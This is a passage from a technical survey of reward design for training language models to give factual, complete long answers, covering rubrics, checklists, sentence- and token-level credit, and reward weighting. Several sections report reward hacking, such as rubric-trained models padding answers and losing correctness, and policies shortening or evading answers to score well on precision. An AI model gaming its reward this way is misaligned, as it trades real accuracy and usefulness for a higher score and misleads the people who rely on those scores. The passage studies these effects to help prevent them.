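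Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, citing the cost. The evaluation used different models from the training, so the policy had not simply learned the quirks of one judge, but both relied on the same claim-checking method. The gains also seem to depend on the starting model. *Only Say What You Know* followed Chen and colleagues in using reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward as a baseline. Across five benchmarks, the average F1@K rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell by about half a point for the two smaller Qwen3 models.

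### Measuring completeness without a full list

Completeness is the hardest property to score because nobody has a full list of the facts an answer should contain. Chen and colleagues count supported claims. This takes little computation once the claims have verdicts, but a claim about immigration law counts as much as one about Leon Wildes.

F1@K uses the same target number K for every question in a set. With K at 32, the answer "Nitrogen, oxygen, argon" has a recall of 3/32, or 9 percent, even though it fully answers a question about the three most common gases in the atmosphere. A policy trained on this measure would learn to pad such answers. The measure would also count 32 supported claims as a complete answer to a question that needs a hundred facts.

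A list written for the particular question avoids this problem, but its contents depend on who wrote it. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made lists for 1,096 real questions. For 649 of them, the list contains every claim from four language models' answers that search results supported. For the other 447, which came from Reddit forums such as r/AskHistorians, it contains facts extracted from highly rated human answers. GPT-4o's recall, the share of listed facts that its answers covered, was 77 percent on the model-made lists and 17 percent on the human-made ones, while its factual precision was similar on both sets of questions (85 and 81 percent). GPT-4o's recall on the model-made lists is inflated because it helped write them. But Qwen2.5-72B didn't help write them, and its recall also dropped, from 64 to 16 percent. These figures don't show whether language models leave out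 much of what people consider worth saying or the human-made lists contain many facts that one person happened to mention.

Such lists do catch evasive answers. When asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama-3.1-70B replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, but gave no reason. Its answer had a factual precision of 100 percent and a recall of 34 percent. Some questions have too many legitimate answers for a complete list, so Liu and colleagues removed requests such as one for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo.

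Not every listed fact matters equally. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, extract facts from retrieved documents and have a language model rate each one from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. Their weighted recall is

weighted recall = total weight of the covered facts / total weight of all listed facts.

If an answer covers only the first of three facts weighted 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, its plain recall is 33 percent and its weighted recall is 50 percent. The six models tested covered the few most important facts better than the full lists of facts.

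The quality of these lists depends on the retrieved documents. In this evaluation, GPT-4o-mini's biographies had a factual precision of 13 percent, whereas Min and colleagues' human checkers had found 58 percent for an early ChatGPT. The retrieved evidence probably lacked many true facts, since the newer model is unlikely to have been so much worse. Those facts would then also be missing from the lists used to measure recall.

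Matching an answer to a list of facts can also introduce errors. *LongRecall* (2025) points out that an answer may convey a listed fact through several statements together, so any combination of its statements could count as a match. Twenty statements have more than a million combinations. Rather than check each one, Jafari and colleagues give a language model all the statements at once and ask whether a careful reader who knew nothing else would be confident that the fact is true.

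### Rubrics as a reward for completeness

A list used for training can be a *rubric*, a checklist of what a good answer to one question should contain. It does not have to include everything true about the subject. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write such checklists with essential, important and optional items, plus common pitfalls. Its instructions define an essential item as one whose omission invalidates the answer.

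Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared rubrics with the kind of detail and relevance terms that Meta used. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a rubric for every question, and a third model merged the two into at most 25 points, some required and some optional. The coverage score is

coverage = 0.8 × (share of required points covered), plus 0.2 × (share of optional points covered) once the answer covers every required point.

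Suppose the rubric for the question about atmospheric gases requires nitrogen, oxygen and argon and lists their percentages as optional. An answer that names nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide scores 0.53. Adding percentages for nitrogen and oxygen gains nothing until the answer also names argon, so the policy can't make up for a missing essential with extra detail. (If a rubric has no optional points, full coverage scores 0.8.)

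Wang and colleagues trained two models with GRPO under five different rewards. Their support reward is 1 if every factual sentence in an answer has support and 0 otherwise. The results below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The last column shows the share of tasks solved on CL-bench, which also uses checklists but has tasks unlike the training questions.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer | CL-bench |
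|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 6.4% |
| Support | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.7% |
| Support, detail, relevance | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 | 2.5% |
| Support, rubric | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 | 7.5% |
| Support, rubric, relevance | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 | 9.5% |
| Rubric | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 | 9.2% |

Training on support alone cut coverage by more than half. In early runs, answers shrank so quickly that the researchers had to penalize very short ones. Adding the rubric nearly tripled coverage, from 0.163 to 0.457, and lowered support by only 1.3 points. With the rubric as the only reward, answers became longer and more complete, but more of them contained unsupported statements than before training.

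Rewarding completeness reduced factual support more for the other model, Qwen3-4B. Training on support alone raised its share of fully supported answers from 21.4 to 41.2 percent. With the rubric added, the share reached only 25.8 percent, so most of the factual gain was lost.

The detail and relevance terms did poorly in the table, but the table did not test Meta's actual reward. Wang and colleagues combined the terms with the all-or-nothing support reward and set λ at 0.1, the value at which Chen and colleagues had seen reward hacking return. On Qwen3-4B, the terms also did better than the published average suggests. Coverage rose on two of the four tests, and the average fell mainly because coverage on biographies written without sources collapsed under every reward.

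A rubric without a factual reward can do more damage than the table shows. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Three leading models compared its medical answers with those of the starting model, using a scale from 1 to 7. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when they did not. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

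This happened with a strong judge that applied the rubrics fairly accurately, so the likely cause is the content of the rubrics. In a sample of nearly 13,000 items, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and 8.6 percent for being correct or for leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what an answer should mention, but they can't list every way it might be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether shifting the weights would fix the problem.

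They also sorted more than 53,000 cases in which the training judge had wrongly given credit. In 36 percent, the item had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29 percent it accepted a related but different statement. Writing one fact per item should prevent many of the errors in the first group.

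### A checklist from the model's own knowledge

A rubric written by a stronger model may include facts that the policy does not know. The policy can cover those items only by guessing, so rewarding completeness may encourage false claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building each checklist from facts that the starting model has already stated correctly.

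The Baidu researchers sample eight answers to each question from the starting model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims and remove duplicates and unimportant items. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this reduced an average of 38 verified claims per question to a checklist of 11.

During training, a small model labels each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward has three main parts:

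- checklist recall = consistent items / all items
- checklist precision = consistent items / (consistent + contradicted items)
- truthfulness = the average score that a separate model gives to all the answer's claims

The truthfulness score is needed because an answer can make false claims about things the checklist doesn't cover. The model that computes it was trained on claims from the starting model that had been verified or refuted, and it scores new claims without a search. It was 83 percent accurate on a balanced test set. The best weights were ¼ for recall, ¼ for precision and ½ for truthfulness. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalize excessive length and bad formatting.

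Suppose an answer is consistent with six of eleven checklist items, contradicts one and omits four. Its checklist recall is 6/11 and its checklist precision is 6/7. If the truthfulness score stays the same, deleting the contradicted claim adds 0.036 to the reward, while correcting it adds 0.058. The reward therefore favours correction over deletion more clearly than factual precision alone does. The policy also has a fair chance of producing the correct fact, because the starting model did so at least once in eight attempts.

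The results for the 14-billion-parameter model show what each part contributes. LongWiki questions are based on Wikipedia articles, and recall on them is calculated with K = 32. The win rate compares answers to LongFact questions with the starting model's answers.

| Reward | Biographies, precision | LongWiki, precision | LongWiki, recall | LongFact, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
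| Checklist | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

Training with the truthfulness reward alone produced the most accurate answers but cut recall on LongWiki by almost half. Training with the checklist reward alone left precision roughly unchanged. With both rewards, the model became clearly more accurate without becoming less complete, although its LongWiki precision was 17 points lower than with the truthfulness reward alone. For comparison, GRPO with FActScore as the main reward reached 54.8 percent on biographies and lowered LongWiki recall to 53.2 percent.

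The win rates near 95 percent overstate the improvement because the opponent was a pretrained model with no instruction training and only ten examples in its prompt. In a more realistic test that started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, precision rose from 61.1 to 65.0 percent on biographies and from 78.8 to 80.8 percent on LongFact. LongFact recall rose from 41 to 69 percent. All these recall figures use a fixed K, so they don't show whether the additional facts were the ones users needed.

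Training steps are also faster with this method than with FActScore. Preparing the checklists and scoring models took about 20 hours, but each training step then took 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 seconds when FActScore supplied the reward, because the new reward needs no searches.

The main limitation is that the checklist can't include facts missing from the starting model's sampled answers. If none of the eight answers lists argon as the third most common gas, argon won't be on the checklist, and an answer that stops after oxygen can get full marks for recall. The training teaches a model to use more of what it has already learned, but it can't reveal gaps in that knowledge. Revealing them would require adding facts from an outside source, and the policy could again only guess some of them.

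## Where in the text the reward is applied

A false claim, unlike an omission, has a location in the text, so a developer can penalize the whole answer, the sentence, the claim or just the tokens that state it. Penalizing a smaller unit makes credit assignment easier but may also change which answers earn the most reward. Wu and colleagues separated these two effects in an experiment on toxic language, published alongside their question-answering study.

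### One reward at the end or one per sentence

They trained GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model, to continue prompts from the web that tend to draw out insults and other toxic text. Perspective, a classifier trained on millions of human judgements, scored the results from 0 (not toxic) to 1. In one version of the training, the policy received a single reward after the last token: 1 minus the toxicity of the text. In the other, each sentence earned the change in toxicity it caused:

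reward for a sentence = toxicity of the text before it − toxicity of the text including it.

Suppose the toxicity is 0 for an empty text, 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third. The three rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5. Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so only the final toxicity remains. The single reward for the same text is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is 1 higher than the sum, as it would be for any text. Adding a constant does not change which text is better, so with the same KL weight both versions have the same best policy and differ only in how often they give a reward.

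Sentence rewards apply the drop of 0.5 at the second sentence, whereas with a single reward at the end, PPO's value model has to learn that the second sentence will lead to a bad score.

In the table, toxicity is the highest score among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger model, and lower values indicate more fluent writing.

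| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 large) | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, although they required a call to the classifier for every sentence.

The two runs also differed in other settings. Wu and colleagues searched the same range for both and chose values that gave similar fluency, which led to a KL weight of 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. A lower KL weight reduces toxicity but normally makes the text less fluent. The run with sentence rewards produced text that was less toxic and more fluent, so the KL weight alone probably doesn't explain its lead.

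The runs also differed in how far back PPO carried credit. When PPO calculated a token's advantage, an unexpected reward 40 tokens later counted for 67 percent of its size in the single-reward run (0.99⁴⁰) and 13 percent in the other (0.95⁴⁰). The single-reward run probably had to carry credit further back because its only reward came at the end. No text was longer than 48 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about answers with dozens of sentences.

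### Why sentence rewards can lengthen answers

For question answering, Wu and colleagues gave each sentence +1 or −1 for factual accuracy. The sum of these rewards is not equivalent to a score for the whole answer, so they change what the model is trained to do as well as how often it is rewarded. Ignoring the weights, an answer with four correct sentences earns 4, while one with eight correct sentences and two false ones earns 6, even though a fifth of it is wrong.

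An extra sentence with probability p of passing the check adds 2p − 1 to the expected reward, which is positive whenever p is above one half. Ten extra sentences that are each 60 percent likely to be correct add, on average, 2 points and four false statements. In the 2023 study, the relevance reward limited the tendency to add such sentences.

Other scoring rules set a different threshold for adding a sentence:

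| Rule | 4 of 4 correct | 8 of 10 correct | Adding a sentence raises the expected reward if its chance of being correct is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of +1 and −1 | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| Average of +1 and −1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | the share of correct sentences so far |
| Sum of +1 and −4 | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| Sum of 0 and −1 | 0 | −2 | never |

Averaging removes the reward for length, and so does counting only errors, so both rules also need a completeness reward. A larger penalty is easier to adjust, since a developer can choose the confidence level at which the policy should add a statement.

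The construction from the toxicity experiment also works for facts. Each sentence's reward would be the change it causes in factual precision. If a true sentence is followed by a false one and another true one, precision goes from 0 to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.67, so the rewards are +1, −0.5 and +0.17. The rewards add up to the final precision, however long the answer is. One drawback is that errors near the end are penalized less. A false sentence after nine true ones lowers precision by only 0.1.

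Some newer methods limit the total reward in an answer. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides a shared reward budget fairly among the sentences, then gives more of each sentence's share to its more important tokens. Extra sentences would therefore split the reward instead of adding to it. However, the method starts from preference scores, and a false sentence should get less than a fair share.

*BALTO* (2026) uses hallucination labels for individual tokens. It penalizes hallucinated tokens, gives compensating rewards to accurate factual ones, and balances the total within each answer. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) adds sentence rewards to two rewards for the whole answer, then normalizes them using each answer's average per token. Sentences within an answer can still receive different advantages, but the scale does not grow with the number of sentences.

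### One advantage for every token

GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose an answer about atmospheric gases is relevant and nearly complete but contains a false claim about carbon dioxide. Compared with the other answers in its group, it has an advantage of +0.9 for relevance, +0.6 for completeness and −0.7 for facts. If training adds these up, every token gets +0.8, and the false claim becomes more likely along with the rest. The factual reward lowers the total from 1.5 to 0.8, but by the same amount for the true claims as for the false one.

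Over many answers, the policy can still learn to avoid false claims, as it did when Chen and colleagues at Meta used a single reward per answer. But *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that the signal weakens as developers add rewards, because a growing share of each token's credit comes from rewards unrelated to that token.

This paper also isolates the effect of placement by comparing its method, MRTPO, with an existing one, GDPO. Both calculate the same separate advantage for each reward. GDPO gives every token the sum of these advantages, while MRTPO gives more of each advantage to the tokens that matter for that reward. MRTPO had the better average on all three tasks and all six models. The tasks were writing database queries, calling software tools and following detailed instructions, so the result supports better placement in general but doesn't show that it makes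 answers more factual.

GRPO's standard formula, as given in *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), also averages over the tokens of each answer. A token in a 400-token answer therefore has a quarter of the influence of one in a 100-token answer with the same advantage, and a penalty on a false claim becomes weaker when the policy writes more text around it.

### From reasoning steps to single claims

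Researchers have tried placing factual rewards more precisely in the reasoning text that many models write before their answer. *KnowRL* (2025) combines the verdicts on all the claims in this text into one factual reward and adds it to the reward for the final answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) presents FSPO, a method that checks each reasoning step and adjusts the advantage of that step's tokens.

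FaithRL, the method of Gui and colleagues, also works step by step. If the answer as a whole has a positive advantage, only the supported steps receive it in full. If the advantage is negative, the unsupported steps take the full penalty. The other steps receive the advantage multiplied by a factor α, and the best results came with α at 0. An unsupported step in a good answer is then neither rewarded nor penalized. (*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a different method that is also called FaithRL.)

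Xie and colleagues examined the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 questions and found that a single step often contained both true and false claims. Giving all the claims in a step the same credit pushed a substantial portion of them in the wrong direction. Their method FARCA, published in August 2026, gives each claim its own credit in four stages.

1. **Link each claim to its tokens.** GPT-4o extracts the claims from a sentence and copies the words that express each one. From "Marie Curie was a famous chemist, physicist, and writer" it takes three claims, and the third is linked only to the word "writer". A set of rules corrects mistakes, such as a link to an earlier mention of the same name, and drops claims that it cannot locate. About 98 percent of the claims found their place in the text.

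2. **Score the claim.** The entailment model HHEM compares the claim with the passages supplied for the question and returns a number h between 0 and 1. The claim score is 2h − 1, so an h of 0.05 gives −0.9.

3. **Test the verdict by removing its evidence.** FARCA deletes the passage sentence most similar to the claim and runs HHEM again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably did not depend on that evidence. The change becomes a reliability between 0 and 1:

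   reliability = σ((change in score − 0.16) / 0.2),

   where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula and 0.16 is the median change in a calibration sample. If deleting the sentence moves the score from −0.9 to −0.57, the reliability is 0.7.

4. **Blend the advantages.** The tokens of the claim receive

   blended advantage = (1 − reliability) × A + reliability × claim score × |A|,

   where A is the advantage of the whole answer and |A| its size without the sign.

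Suppose a false claim scores −0.9 in the answer with an advantage of 0.8. With a reliability of 0.7, the claim's tokens receive 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.264, so the claim becomes less likely although the answer was good. With a reliability of 0.2, they receive 0.496, so the claim becomes more likely despite being false. The sign changes at a reliability of about 0.53. The formula can also make a true claim in a bad answer more likely. With an advantage of −0.8, a claim score of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.7, the result is +0.264.

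The average reliability during training was 0.51, slightly below the point where the sign changes in this example. At that value, a claim scoring −0.9 in the good answer receives an advantage of only 0.02. This fits with Xie and colleagues' observation that the blending reversed the direction for about 11 percent of the claims and left it unchanged for most of the others.

The reliability test seems poorly suited to invented details. If the passages never mention a dinner that William Ramsay gave for his students, deleting a sentence doesn't change the verdict, and the formula gives its lowest possible reliability, 0.31. The invented claim's tokens then receive +0.33 in the good answer. A claim that contradicts the passages should get a stronger correction, because deleting the contradicting sentence is more likely to change the score.

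Linking also fails to separate claims that share their words. "Both men won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1904" makes a true claim about Ramsay and a false one about Lord Rayleigh. FARCA averages the advantages of overlapping claims. With scores of 0.9 and −0.9 and a reliability of 0.7 for each, the shared tokens receive 0.24, so training still rewards the false claim. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, A is zero and the verdicts on single claims have no effect.

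### Results for FARCA and its rivals

Xie and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,500 mathematics problems. The table shows the average score on four hallucination benchmarks (SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval-QA), where higher is better.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.94 | 13.45 |
| GRPO without a factual reward | 23.21 | 18.03 |
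| KnowRL | 22.66 | 17.95 |
| FSPO | 20.04 | 16.18 |
| FaithRL | 23.61 | 18.36 |
| FARCA | 25.36 | 20.57 |

In one paper, KnowRL and FSPO both did worse than GRPO with no factual reward, so adding a dedicated factual reward does not always help. Applying the reward at a finer level does not always help either, since FSPO works step by step and scored below KnowRL. But *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* reports that FSPO clearly beat both plain GRPO and GRPO with a factual reward for the whole answer. These results conflict, and in each paper the new method outperforms the methods it is compared with.

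The ablation is more informative because it changes one part at a time. When Xie and colleagues removed token linking and gave every token in a sentence the average of its claims' advantages, the score for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 25.36 to 24.40, which is a little under half of FARCA's lead over plain GRPO. Treating every verdict as fully reliable lowered the score nearly as much, to 24.43. On TruthfulQA, the difference from removing token linking is about 7 of 817 questions, which could be chance, although the version without linking scored lower on all four benchmarks.

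FARCA scored 63.2 percent on the mathematics test MATH-500, compared with 53.2 percent for GRPO on the same data. This gap is hard to explain by where the reward is applied, because both runs used standard GRPO for the mathematics problems. More accurate credit for facts might carry over to mathematics, but some other difference between the runs may also have contributed.

The FaithRL ablation separates the effect of where a reward is applied from the effect of what it rewards. Gui and colleagues changed the answer-level reward to treat refusals differently from wrong answers, and separately added the step-level adjustment. The figures are averages over three question sets for Qwen2.5-7B. Correct answers include justified refusals, and the remainder are unnecessary refusals.

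| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the step-level adjustment | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| GRPO with the new answer-level reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The new answer-level reward reduced wrong answers by 5.6 points, more than twice as much as the step-level adjustment did. Adding the adjustment to the new reward reduced wrong answers by another 1.5 points and recovered most of the lost correct answers. Changing what the reward measured therefore helped more here than changing where it was applied, but both helped.

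All these methods reward the reasoning text rather than a long answer, and the final answers in their training data are mostly a name, a date or a short phrase. FARCA and FaithRL also need passages that contain the evidence, and FaithRL needs the required passages to be marked.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested one such method, KnowRL, on a long task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with it and asked the model for biographies. The number of claims per answer rose from 27.6 to 29.8, while factual precision fell from 35.1 to 28.1 percent. On open-ended prompts, the factual term of the reward gave no useful signal, partly because it looks up Wikipedia pages by title and an ordinary question doesn't supply one.

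### Sentence-level preference training

Preference training can also use verdicts on single sentences, and the studies of this approach do include answers several sentences long. In ordinary DPO, the chosen answer may contain false sentences and the rejected answer true ones, but the loss still makes the whole chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, solved this by leaving such sentences out of the loss. Because an answer's probability is a product, the term ln(p/p₀) in the DPO loss is a sum over sentences, and dropping a sentence means dropping its term:

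- for the chosen answer, add ln(p/p₀) over the true sentences only
- for the rejected answer, add ln(p/p₀) over the false sentences only

Suppose the chosen answer has two true sentences, with values of 1.0 and 0.5, and a false one with a value of 0.8. Standard DPO uses the total of 2.3, so making the false sentence more likely lowers the loss. Mask-DPO leaves out the false sentence and uses 1.5. The mask does not penalize that sentence, so the policy learns to avoid false statements only from rejected answers.

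To build the pairs, Gu and colleagues had the policy, Llama-3.1-8B, write several answers to each of about 8,000 questions. ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations, labelled every sentence. For each question, the answer with the largest share of true sentences became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest share became the rejected answer. The table shows results on 177 new questions.

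| Training | True sentences (ANAH-v2) | Supported claims (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Standard DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

ANAH-v2 also supplied the training labels, so the FActScore column is the fairer test. On both measures, about two-thirds of the improvement came from choosing pairs by factual accuracy and about one-third from the mask. On biographies, which were not part of the training, Mask-DPO raised FActScore's factual precision from 30.3 to 39.4 percent. But supported claims per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, so part of the gain in accuracy came from including fewer claims.

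Of these studies, this one comes closest to varying only density on factual answers, because its two versions share the same pairs and verdicts. However, the mask discards part of the training text as well as moving the signal, and the answers averaged only about four sentences.

*FactAlign* adds a sentence-level loss to an answer-level one. It builds on Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which labels each answer as desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs of preferred and rejected answers. An answer is desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75. For the sentence-level loss, each sentence is treated as a reply to the prompt plus the preceding sentences, and is desirable only if all its claims have support.

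After one round of training Gemma-2B with both the answer-level and sentence-level losses, F1@100 was 77.1 and factual precision was 78.4 percent. With the answer-level loss alone, they were 73.1 and 73.3 percent. The starting model, which had not been trained for accuracy, had a precision of 77.4 percent, so the answer-level loss alone lowered precision and adding the sentence-level loss prevented this. The drop in precision is probably because F1@100 rewards long answers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of density either, because the sentence-level loss also applies a stricter standard of accuracy and occasionally made training unstable.

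After all three rounds, factual precision was only 2.2 points above the starting model's, while the number of claims per answer had doubled from 67 to 135. F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5, mostly because the answers were longer.

Amatya and colleagues could reproduce only part of this. In their tests, the published FactAlign model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting point. A model they trained without the general preference data used in the original training scored 2.6 points below its baseline. The original study had also found no gain without those data.

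They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with five methods and compared the results on the same biographies. Factual precision was 35.1 percent before training, 34.3 percent with FactAlign and 34.2 percent with the whole-answer reward of Chen and colleagues, so neither reward density improved it. They ran each method once, updated only a small set of added parameters and trained with the whole-answer reward for a tenth of its published steps, so the comparison may understate what FactAlign and the whole-answer reward can do.

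### Longer texts and the cost of density

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) compares one reward per long document with rewards for shorter segments. Rewarding shorter segments can help by making the updates less noisy, even if it does not identify the right passage. The paper uses a baseline to separate these effects and finds that less noise alone cannot explain the gains. However, it measures writing quality, not factual accuracy. None of these studies runs a comparable experiment that changes only the density of a factual reward in long answers.

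A denser reward also may not be worth the extra compute. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored each step of a solution by letting the model continue from that point several times. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this beat GRPO after the same number of updates, but the continuations made up 91 percent of all generated tokens. With equal training time, the dense reward finished 7.8 points behind, and none of the four dense variants they tried did better than GRPO.

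A factual verifier does not need such continuations. Claim-by-claim pipelines already produce a verdict for every claim, even when training uses only the average, so the main additional work is finding the tokens that match each claim. Gui and colleagues found that checking and weighting each step added 13.7 percent to GRPO's GPU time. If a developer already has claim-level verdicts, trying them on the claims' own tokens takes fairly little extra work.

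## Combining the signals: weights, thresholds and all-or-nothing rewards

Training adds the rewards together wherever they are assigned in the text, so a factual penalty discourages a false statement only if that statement doesn't gain more from the other rewards. The weights set how much relevance, detail or approval makes up for one false statement.

### Weights as exchange rates

Wu and colleagues gave the factuality reward a weight of 0.5 and the relevance reward a weight of 0.3. The table shows the combined reward for one sentence, excluding completeness, at those weights and with the two swapped.

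| Sentence | Facts 0.5, relevance 0.3 | Facts 0.3, relevance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True and relevant, one clause | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| True but irrelevant, one clause | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| False but relevant, one clause | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| False but relevant, two clauses | +0.1 | +0.7 |

At the published weights, the policy gets more reward for leaving out a false one-clause sentence than for writing it. Swapping the weights reverses this. The last row shows that the published weights can also reward a false sentence. The 2023 method scores facts once per sentence but relevance once per clause, so adding a second clause with a comma is enough to make a false sentence increase the total reward.

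These reward values matter most when the policy has to guess, because a true and relevant sentence always earns more than a false one. A relevant one-clause sentence with probability p of being true earns 0.5 × (2p − 1) + 0.3 on average, which is positive whenever p is above 20 percent, compared with 50 percent under the factual reward alone. The relevance reward therefore encourages guessing, even though its labels are unrelated to guessing.

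Factual precision can outweigh relevance in the same way. Meta's reward adds up to almost 1 for factual precision and at most 0.1 for relevance. Amatya and colleagues asked a model trained on the factual part of this reward for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. That answer scores 0.93 for facts and 0 for relevance. An answer about Suarez with two supported claims out of four would score 2/5 for facts and at most 0.1 for relevance, for a total of at most 0.5. A model from a second training run that included the relevance term behaved much like the first. However, both runs were short, and Meta's full-length training did benefit from the term.

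A developer could make the factual weight so large that the other rewards can't make up for a false claim. Suppose the other rewards together vary by 1 point between answers, and one false claim among twenty lowers factual precision by 0.05. The weight on precision then has to exceed 20. At that weight, a single wrong verdict on a claim also outweighs the other rewards, and relevance and completeness only affect the ranking of answers with the same measured precision.

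### Rewards on different scales

The weights in the formula mean little unless the rewards vary by similar amounts. The table shows four answers to one prompt, each with a factual score between 0 and 1 and a preference model's approval score, which has no fixed scale. The last four columns are GRPO advantages.

| Answer | Facts | Approval | Raw sum | From the raw sum | Facts alone | Approval alone | Both, normalized separately |
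|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 1.90 | −1.34 | +1.34 | −1.34 | 0 |
| B | 0.85 | 3 | 3.85 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 | 5 | 5.80 | +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.45 | 0 |
| D | 0.75 | 7 | 7.75 | +1.34 | −1.34 | +1.34 | 0 |

Adding the raw scores gives the same advantages as approval alone, so the factual reward has no effect and training pushes hardest towards the least accurate answer. The factual reward would need a weight of 40 to balance approval here. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, notes that when GRPO normalizes only the sum, the components with the highest variance can dominate it, even if the others have substantial weights.

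Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalizing each reward within the group, then applying the weights and adding the results. A final rescaling over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. With equal weights, the normalized rewards in the table now cancel exactly, and the policy learns nothing from this group. Doubling the weight on facts gives answer A an advantage of +1.34 before the rescaling, so the weights again have the effect the developer intended.

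Separate normalization also keeps information that GRPO loses. Suppose two answers are graded on two pass-or-fail tests, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it passes one test or both, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for passing both. In five training runs on software-tool use with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2 percent to 32.8 percent, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not work as an alternative, because the model then never learned the format.

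The method has a drawback for factual rewards, because it resets the trade-off between rewards for every prompt, according to how much the answers happen to differ. In the table, one point of approval makes up for a loss of 0.025 in factual precision. Like ordinary GRPO, the method also magnifies factual differences that are too small for a verifier to measure reliably.

### Thresholds, products and gates

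Even well-scaled weights may not set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with one reward for a correct solution and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how many solutions ran over the limit, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect.

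They then made the easier reward conditional on the harder one, so a short solution earned the length reward only if it was also correct. A rule like this is a *gate*. The results are for AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
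| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With a plain sum, both methods made the model less accurate than before training, even though correctness had its own reward, weighted the same as length. Only the gate combined with separate normalization raised accuracy above the starting point. On four easier tests, the gate helped GDPO less or not at all. A reward for a confident tone is probably easy to earn in this sense, and a reward for recalling an obscure fact hard, but the experiment relied on solutions that a program can check exactly.

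The rule for combining the signals changes which long answer gets the highest reward. In the next table, quality combines relevance, completeness and style into a score from 0 to 1. The gate rewards quality only if factual precision is at least 0.9. The empty answer counts as fully precise because it contains no false claims.

| Answer | Precision | Quality | Average | Product | Gate | Precision + gated quality | All-or-nothing |
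|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but thin | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Detailed, one claim in ten false | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
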